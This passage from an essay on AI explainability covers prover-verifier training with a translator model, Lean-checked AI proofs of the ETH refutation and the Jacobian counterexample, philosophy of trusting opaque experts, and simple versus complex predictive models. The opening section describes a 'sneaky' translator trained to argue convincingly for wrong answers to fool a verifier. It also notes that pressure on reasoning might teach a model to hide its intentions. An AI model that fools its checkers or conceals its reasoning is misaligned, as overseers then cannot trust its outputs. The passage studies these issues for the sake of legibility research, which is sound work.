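The legibility tax might arise because the prover's solution was both its working and its explanation, so making it easier to read may have interfered with solving the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They thought this might also be safer, since pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

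Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. The translator also has two roles. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and argue for it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

They also loosened the definition of completeness. If τ(x) is the translated solution to problem x, it becomes

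$$\text{correct}(x, \tau(x)) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \tau(x)) = 1$$

The verifier must accept every correct solution, but the system no longer has to solve every problem. This seems more sensible, because a student who can prove only half the theorems in a book has still written proofs that can be checked.

On 1,024 new problems, the systems got these shares right:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
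| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, while the joint method lost more than half. This suggests that much of the legibility tax comes from the training method and isn't inherent. The comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage, though, because the joint model had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low score.

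"Faithful" also means much less here than it does elsewhere in the study of explanation. The translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. This measures fidelity, so the translator could discard the solver's whole argument, write a new one and still count as faithful. As an account of how the solver reasoned, the translation might be no better than the second clinic's letter about blood pressure. This is harmless if the new argument is valid and the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right.

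It's more worrying when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, because the faithful translator then has to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are trying to trick the verifier in this case, so the reader is protected only if the verifier is good enough to reject the wrong answer. The 56.9% figure doesn't show how often the verifier did so.

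Kim and Lee also did not test whether people could check the translations. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. Their models were small, with seven billion parameters each for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier, and the training used known answers throughout. The experiment is a good reason to build larger versions and test them with people, but it doesn't show that a translator could make a much stronger system's answers checkable.

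### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking works best in mathematics. When OpenAI announced an AI proof in geometry in May 2026, it called mathematics a particularly clear test of reasoning, because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Computers can check them too. A proof written in the programming language Lean spells out every step, and a program confirms that each one follows by the rules of logic. Unlike the verifiers in the game, this program isn't affected by a confident style. In a report on another OpenAI proof, Scientific American said that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

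In October 2026 this kind of checking settled a major question in computer science about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" can all hold at once. Anyone can check a proposed set of values by reading down the list. Finding a set that works is harder, because with n variables there are $2^n$ combinations to try, which is already more than a billion for 30 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is the conjecture that no method avoids this kind of growth: for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

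In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted it. The AI found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The factor multiplying n in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

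Anthropic soon released its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof. The paper appeared online with the label "Primarily AI-generated text" and another that put human understanding at "some parts". That second label would be odd on a traditional proof, because nobody could vouch for a proof that no person fully understood. With Lean, people can be confident that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

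Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, responds similarly to an AI proof of a problem he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct, given the reported Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. Aaronson (2026), another computer scientist, heard about the refutation while he and his colleagues were still struggling "to digest the previous courses".

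Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement has its intended meaning. He also worked out that the algorithm that achieves the main bound just tries every combination on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm offers no speedup on any input a computer could store. The theorem is still true, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted it might expect faster software.

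### Simpler proofs of the same result

Reading the machine-checked proof isn't a good way to understand the result, because the small logical steps that a computer needs get in a person's way. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, point out that even mathematicians can find machine-generated proofs hard to interpret. They studied a program that uses logic to detect events such as illegal fishing, and showed its reasoning to 123 online participants and five experts at several levels of detail. People generally preferred the fuller versions, but they wanted the low-level logical steps taken out. (The study measured how satisfied people were, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they had learned.)

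Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a new proof instead of just trimming steps from OpenAI's. Fortnow praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bound, and recommends that readers who want to understand the refutation start with O'Donnell's. To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm only has to beat $2^{cn}$ for every c, by any margin. O'Donnell and Kintali could therefore give up some of the algorithm's speed for a simpler argument and still reach the same conclusion with full certainty. Kirchner's helpful prover, by contrast, gave up some accuracy to be simpler.

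A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that they relied on ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and formalize their sketches, but that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. AI helped them find a proof that was easier to understand than the first ones AI had produced.

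Understanding a result also shows people where it applies. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Programmers can translate that problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that it cancels the gain. Nobody could learn this just from knowing that Lean had accepted the proof.

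### The Jacobian counterexample

Another result from 2026 is short enough to check by hand, but it was baffling at first. The Jacobian conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a function has a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. Wherever this isn't zero, the function is reversible nearby, which means that someone who knows the output and roughly where the input was can recover the input exactly. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function is reversible overall, so the input can be recovered from the output alone.

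In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three. The formula is shorter with two abbreviations, $u = 1 + xy$ and $w = u^2z + y^2(1+3u)$:

$$F(x,y,z) = \bigl(\,uw,\;\; y + 3xw,\;\; x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)\,\bigr)$$

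Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls verifying this a tedious but simple calculus exercise. The rest of the check is arithmetic, which shows that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the third number of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since two inputs share an output, nobody can recover the input from the output alone, and the conjecture is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a different proof checker, Isabelle, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

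The check left no doubt that the formula worked, but it did not show why such a formula should exist. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". For a function of this complexity, a constant determinant requires up to 1,329 coefficients to equal zero, while each of the function's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would have been very unlikely to find the formula.

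Other mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically, and Tao wrote his own version to reduce the number of miracles. He starts from something familiar, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Take

$$(t-1)\,(t-2)\,(t-3)$$

Someone who sees only this product can't tell which of the three factors was the linear polynomial and which two made up the quadratic, so multiplication isn't reversible overall. But suppose we know that the linear factor was close to t − 1, and the product has roots at 1.01, 2.02 and 2.99. Then the linear factor must have been t − 1.01. Multiplication is therefore reversible nearby, as long as the linear factor doesn't share a root with the quadratic. The conjecture ruled out this combination of being reversible nearby but not overall.

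Tao still has to get from there to a function that takes three numbers and returns three. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and a cubic has four, so he imposes two conditions. The first sets to 1 a combination of the five coefficients that is zero only when the two factors share a root. This ensures that the factors have no root in common, and it rules out getting the same product by doubling one factor and halving the other. The second sets one coefficient of the cubic to 1. That leaves three free numbers on each side, and a change of coordinates then gives Fable's formula.

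The shared output is no longer mysterious either. In Tao's coordinates, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

$$s^2t - \tfrac{1}{4}t^3 = t\,\bigl(s - \tfrac{1}{2}t\bigr)\bigl(s + \tfrac{1}{2}t\bigr)$$

The input (0, 0, −1/4) corresponds to choosing t as the linear factor, and (1, −3/2, 13/2) corresponds to choosing s − t/2. The remaining factor gives a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same output.

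None of this describes how Fable found the formula. Tao reached the same function by a new route, using an AI chatbot to talk through the problem and confirm some of the calculations, and a reader can follow it without knowing Fable's. The route requires the pairs of polynomials that meet both conditions to form a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space. Of the three essentially different ways to choose the second condition, only one makes that happen. Tao can verify this remaining miracle with a page of algebra, but he says he doesn't yet have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

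## The case for relying on a track record instead of an explanation

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can confirm that Fable's formula disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Most opaque conclusions can't be checked this way. A patient told she needs an operation can't follow or verify the surgeon's reasoning, so she relies on the surgeon's training and on how earlier patients fared. Some philosophers think people can rely on opaque AI systems in much the same way. A stronger view is that asking a good judge for reasons can make the judgments worse.

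### Deferring to experts

Ross builds on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that people can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a conclusion, even if they couldn't carry out the expert's inquiry or assess the evidence from it. He thought it was then more rational for them to accept the expert's conclusion than to trust their own. In Ross's view, people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and there are other signs. For example, medical boards license doctors and can revoke their licenses, and independent experts often reach the same answer.

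Ross would allow opaque AI in decisions that matter only under strict conditions. The task must be one that neither people nor transparent models already do on the same scale, and that transparent models can't do in practice. Explaining the opaque model must take longer than the task allows, and the benefits of success must outweigh the harm from failure. Ross accepts that many current uses might not qualify. If a court could get equally good predictions from a short rule list, it would have to use the list, which is close to what Rudin wants.

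Licensing is the hardest part to copy. People trust medical boards because the boards have a long history of certifying competent doctors, and AI has no comparable history. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in training epochs instead of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so a model trained for a thousand epochs has seen the same cases a thousand times, which is weak evidence that it will handle new ones well. Ross also suggests training several opaque models with different designs on different data and checking whether they agree, which is more promising.

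### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert endorsing it. When both endorse it, the novice should multiply the odds that H is true by

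$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts at even odds. The first endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which makes the claim 80% likely. If the second expert judges independently, a second endorsement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, and the claim stays at 80%. For the same reason, a thousand followers who repeat whatever a guru says don't make the guru more credible. The same is true of Ross's models. If two networks learned to detect COVID-19 by relying on the same telltale markers in X-rays, their agreement would add little evidence.

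Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can judge an expert's record without being able to judge the expert's answers when they are given, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

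A good record is most convincing when each question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of thousands. But if a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right by luck.

The other kinds of evidence are easier to misread than a track record. A novice may notice that only one of two debaters answers every objection, but the difference could be due to coaching. Bias can be easier to look up. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A company that reports its own AI system's track record has a similar interest in the result.

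### Reliability is more than past accuracy

*Reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. They described four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

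*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. On this account, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, that is, if it tends to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases. A track record is evidence of that tendency. Durán also considers the algorithm's technical performance, how far it draws on established science, and whether its results survive criticism from other researchers.

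One of Durán's examples shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from other people by their faces. Given one photo of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it apparently hadn't just memorized the photos. Durán still thinks the network's output wouldn't justify believing that someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no research on criminality.

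A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgments.

This theory is more plausible than simple trust in past results, but it also depends more on explanation. Durán cites the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective as a case where criticism from doctors exposes a problem. But the doctors could object only because a readable rule had revealed the mistake, which could not be seen from the neural network's accuracy.

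### When a demand for reasons makes judgment worse

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that asking for reasons can do harm. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo uses tree search to play out possible sequences of moves, which any Go player can read. But it also uses a neural network to estimate how promising each position is. That estimate draws on a huge number of earlier games, and it's extremely hard to say how any one of them affected it.

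Suppose someone asks why AlphaGo's network rated a position highly. Programmers could easily have AlphaGo find and display a few lines of play that turn out as the network predicted. A novice might well find them convincing, but would learn very little about the reason for the rating.

A hypothetical example shows the problem with lines chosen this way. Suppose 70 of 100 plausible continuations lead to a win from a good position, and 30 of 100 from a bad one. If the program picks three continuations at random, all three will be wins about 34% of the time in the good position and 3% of the time in the bad one, so three wins are fairly strong evidence that the position is good. But if the program searches for three wins, it will find them in either position, so they are not evidence that the position is good.

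Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. Much of their skill is trained judgment they can't put into words, and a separate mental process produces justifications for it. One sign of this is that experts often don't change their minds when somebody refutes their argument, because their conclusion never depended on it.

He describes three risks of insisting on reasons. People feel pressure to invent them. They may also start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. For example, a Go master who played only the moves he could best justify to a novice would play worse. Finally, people may give up a sound judgment because someone has refuted a bad argument for it.

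Radiologists who sense a problem in a mammogram but can't locate it would have to guess if a hospital made them mark a spot before recalling the patient. A colleague who found nothing at that spot might then dismiss a warning worth following up.

Kulveit thinks experts should still answer questions about a judgment they can't fully explain, by saying where it comes from and how often similar judgments have been right. In his example, someone doubts that a friend would benefit from Getting Things Done, a productivity system, but can't say exactly why. Pressed for a reason, she might cite weak studies she saw on Twitter, then drop her doubts when a listener criticizes the studies. It would be better to say that the feeling comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

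That is a more honest answer, but "more than half" doesn't mean much without a comparison. If nine in ten people abandon such systems anyway, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Experts with poor intuition can also say that their judgment is too subtle to explain, so a listener needs the record, and something to compare it with, to tell them apart from the good ones. (In some fields the better record belongs to a simple formula.)

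### How people misreport their reasons

Psychologists have shown that people can invent reasons without realizing it. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passersby in a store to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

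*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses later experiments on *choice blindness*. Participants look at photographs of two faces and choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most people don't notice the switch, and they sincerely explain a choice they never made. In an early version, 120 participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches.

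These experiments show that people can sincerely give a false reason, but they don't measure how often experts do. The stockings were identical, so people had no real difference to cite, and neither choice had serious consequences. When a doctor says she diagnosed flu because of a fever and a cough, those may well be the symptoms she relied on.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters draws a different lesson from choice blindness. When participants later saw the same pairs of faces, they kept choosing the face they had originally rejected but then defended. In another experiment, people rated a political statement, and the researchers then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many accepted this and explained "their" opinion. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

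Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, so she has an incentive to make her stated reason true from then on. A program such as LIME does not change the model it explains. If LIME attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity. Peters also worries that people will trust a machine's reasons because they assume there is a commitment behind them.

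This is a good reason to ask officials to explain themselves, though it helps later applicants more than the one just rejected. Peters argues that people's stated reasons must be fairly reliable because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. That is weaker evidence, since a rejected applicant seldom sees how the recruiter treated anyone else. Peters also knew of no study that directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

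The same experiments also support Kulveit's worry, because the participants became more consistent by adopting a preference they hadn't had before. If a radiologist invents a reason for a good hunch and then sticks to it, her decisions will be easier to predict but may be less accurate. Consistency matters a great deal in a judge, because people in similar situations should get similar treatment, but a patient with a possible tumor mostly needs an accurate diagnosis.

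### Where track records run out

It takes a very long track record to rule out rare failures. A system that makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would need roughly 30,000 cases without a serious mistake, all of them similar to the cases the system will face later.

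Some answers never become obvious to a novice. Dana's lender refused her a loan, so it won't find out whether she would have repaid it. Goldman notes that a juror can't research the records of two expert witnesses during a trial. Kulveit sees a similar problem in AI safety, where he thinks disagreements between leading researchers such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky often come down to taste. Outsiders are like novices watching two Go masters disagree about a position, except that they can't have the researchers play a game to find out who is right.

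A record can also go out of date. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the intensive care that made the model's predictions accurate. A software update can have the same effect. Epic's 2022 sepsis model works differently from the 2018 one, so the earlier results are weak evidence of how well it performs.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when she and an AI system disagree. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that this isn't currently enough to resolve such disagreements. One difficulty is that average reliability may not apply to the patient in question. A system that is right more often overall could still be less accurate than the doctor for people with asthma.

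### Is AI held to a double standard?

It may seem unfair to reject unexplained judgments from machines when people accept them from doctors and judges. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds and then find a respectable reason for the decision. Even after months of thought, people usually explain a decision in a few sentences about what they wanted and believed. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think AI systems should give explanations of this kind, and that nobody should generally have to describe a system's inner workings.

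Psychologists have found some support for this diagnosis. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the demand for transparent algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard for algorithms and people. Its example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Explaining this in terms of beliefs, by saying the system "thought" the plane was climbing, would be accurate but would leave out the design flaw that engineers needed to fix. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and redesign an algorithm much more easily than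 a brain, so they are more responsible for what an algorithm does.

The argument from responsibility is strong, but the crash is less helpful for understanding neural networks. Engineers could find the fault in Boeing's system by examining its design, but reading a network's weights seldom shows why it made a mistake.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be as opaque as machines, but argues that opacity is more dangerous in machines. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we have a good idea of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. They might discriminate in ways that no person would, or pursue a goal with no concern for human welfare, and still give plausible reasons.

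Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people have to be. His argument is also a reason to demand longer and more varied track records from AI. Patients can learn something about a new surgeon from experience with past ones, because surgeons have similar minds and training, but we may learn much less about a new neural network from experience with another.

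## Does a simpler process lose accuracy?

The case for replacing an opaque process is much weaker if the replacement makes more mistakes. A patient might reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis with no explanation to a clear but wrong one. Long before machine learning, psychologists began testing for this loss of accuracy by comparing experts with formulas short enough to work out by hand.

### Experts and formulas

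In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which trained judges and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and found that the formulas did better. Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes still found no study in which judges predicted better than formulas when both used the same recorded information.

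One of his examples comes from the University of Oregon, where faculty members rated 111 psychology graduate students. A formula predicted the ratings from each student's admission test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college. Its predictions for students it had not been fitted to had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though only 23 students could be compared.

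Dawes then skipped the fitting. He put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, and the correlation rose to 0.48. He calls such a formula *improper*, because nobody has chosen its weights to match the outcomes. Four of the comparisons he reports look like this:

| What they predicted | Judges | Formula imitating a judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
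|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Researchers fitted the imitating formulas to the judges' predictions, without using the real outcomes. Each formula is therefore a surrogate model of a judge, and on average the surrogates predicted the outcomes better than the judges did. So when a surrogate disagrees with the original, the surrogate is sometimes right.

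One explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently, while a formula applies them the same way every time. But formulas with random weights did about as well or better, as long as each measure counted in the right direction, so the judges' sense of how much each measure mattered added very little. Their useful knowledge was which measures to look at and whether a high value was good or bad.

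In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, expert doctors graded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then gave each patient an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined their grades for the biopsy features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of formulas that imitate experts. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the formulas that imitated them. A reanalysis that rescaled the inputs reversed the result. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right about 80% of the time.

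Grove and Meehl looked at 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formal methods almost always equaled or beat human judgment. In a later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). Formal methods include any fixed procedure, even a complicated one.

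These results are about combining information that somebody has already recorded. They don't show that a formula could replace the radiologist who senses cancer in a mammogram, because the formula has no access to what she sees. But it could use her score, on a scale of 0 to 100, as an input.

### Why a cruder method can predict better

It seems odd that equal weights could beat fitted ones, since fitted weights are by definition the best match for the data. The trouble is that they also match accidents in the data. Suppose an outcome y is a true value f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². A method that learns from past cases produces an estimate $\hat f$, which would have come out differently with another set of cases. Its average squared error on a new case is

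$$E\bigl[(y-\hat f(x))^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \bigl(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}\bigl(\hat f(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is noise that no method can remove. The second is the square of the *bias*, which is how far off the method is on average. The third is the *variance*, which is how much its estimates vary from one set of past cases to another. Simple methods tend to have more bias and less variance than flexible ones.

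For example, suppose that 30% of borrowers with a clean record default, and 40% of borrowers with a late payment do. A lender has to estimate this from past loans. The flexible method estimates a separate rate for each group. The simple method ignores late payments and uses one rate for everyone, so on average it is 5 points off for each group. The errors, averaged over the two groups, are:

| Past loans per group | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
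|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One rate | 0.0025 | 0.0113 | 0.0138 |
| 10 | Two rates | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 100 | One rate | 0.0025 | 0.0011 | 0.0036 |
| 100 | Two rates | 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

With ten loans per group, the lender does better by ignoring a relevant fact. The methods tie at 45 loans per group, and above that the flexible one is better. The tie point also depends on how random the outcomes are. If the true rates were 0% and 10%, the gap between the groups would be the same but the outcomes would be much less random, and the methods would tie at nine loans per group.

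In *Model complexity*, Collins explains the success of equal weights in the same way. Equal weights are biased, but they don't change with the sample. Dawes reports that a regression may need 15 or 20 cases for every input before its fitted weights beat equal ones. Wrong weights also reduce accuracy less than people expect. If X and Y are unrelated and vary by the same amount, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

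### From noise to a simple model

That explains why simple methods do well with little data, but they are often about as accurate as complex ones on large datasets too. Rudin and her colleagues explain this with an idea from Leo Breiman, the statistician behind the heart attack test. In 2001 he pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same killing.

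The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind that does almost as well as the best one:

$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and $\hat L(f)$ is the share of past cases that f gets wrong. The best model is $\hat f$, and θ is how much higher another model's error rate can be. With θ = 0.01, the set includes every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

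Noise can enlarge this set. Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 10%. If a fifth of outcomes then flip at random, the error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. With an allowance of 4 points, the noise brings the worse model into the set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that includes the decisions of the person building the model:

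1. Noise makes a model's measured accuracy less certain. In the example above, the better model's error rate on 500 test cases would have a standard error of about 1 point before the flips and 1.9 points after them.
2. Models therefore do worse on new cases than their results on past cases suggest.
3. The builder notices this by testing on cases held back from training, and switches to a simpler kind of model.
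4. Among simpler models, a larger share are nearly as good as the best. Extra depth in a decision tree, for instance, creates many more bad trees than good ones.

The last part of the argument is that a large Rashomon set probably contains a model even simpler than the ones the builder is considering. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. For a 99% chance that the sample includes a good model, it needs about 460 models if 1% of all models are good, and about 4.6 million if only one in a million is.

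Real simple models aren't a random sample, so the main theorem instead assumes that every good complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold B separate balls of radius δ, each centered on a complicated model, then each ball contains a different simple model, so at least B simple models predict almost as well as the best model.

This argument relies heavily on the assumption about distance. If δ is tiny, the argument assumes that simple models can copy complicated ones, which is most of the conclusion. A large Rashomon set helps because it allows a larger δ. The assumption is plausible for decision trees, since shallow trees can often approximate deeper ones. But few people would expect a short list of rules about pixels to come close to a network that recognizes faces.

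The theorem also needs a measure of error that changes only slightly when the model changes slightly. The 2023 results on noise mostly measure error by counting wrong answers, which doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem and the noise results don't combine into a single proof. Semenova and colleagues say that most of the theorem's conditions are hard to verify in practice, and they add in the later paper that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

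The results of those experiments were in the expected direction. The researchers introduced random errors into up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the decision trees in each Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees rose as the errors increased. In four datasets, they used cross-validation (repeated testing on held-back cases) to set the depth of a tree, and the selected trees became shallower as the errors increased.

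### Loans and arrests

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO released data on people's credit histories for a competition to explain black-box models. The task was to predict who would default. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the organizers thought that no model of this data could be both accurate and interpretable. These are some of the results:

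| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| One decision tree with seven endpoints | about 72% |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The results varied by about two points from one test to another, so they don't establish that the two-layer model is the best. But the complicated models had no visible advantage over a tree that fits on an index card and took an algorithm about eight seconds to find.

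The models also reached similar accuracy in different ways. When the researchers scrambled a risk estimate from an outside source, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18%, but the two-layer model's by only 1%. The two-layer model relied more on how many recent credit inquiries a person had. A lender that truthfully explained either model would give a reason that a similarly accurate model barely uses.

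The best-known result of this kind comes from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted new offenses about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. The formula was right about 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Farid thinks COMPAS has hit a ceiling, and calls the pattern behind the simple formula "kind of obvious".

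People with little or no expertise in criminal justice also matched COMPAS in that study, which seems to contradict Meehl. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. But the participants had seen only a few relevant facts about each defendant, and they learned after every guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get such quick feedback. When the researchers predicted violent crime instead, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS and the regression both scored 89%. (So would a rule that nobody will commit a violent crime, which is why accuracy alone can be a poor measure.)

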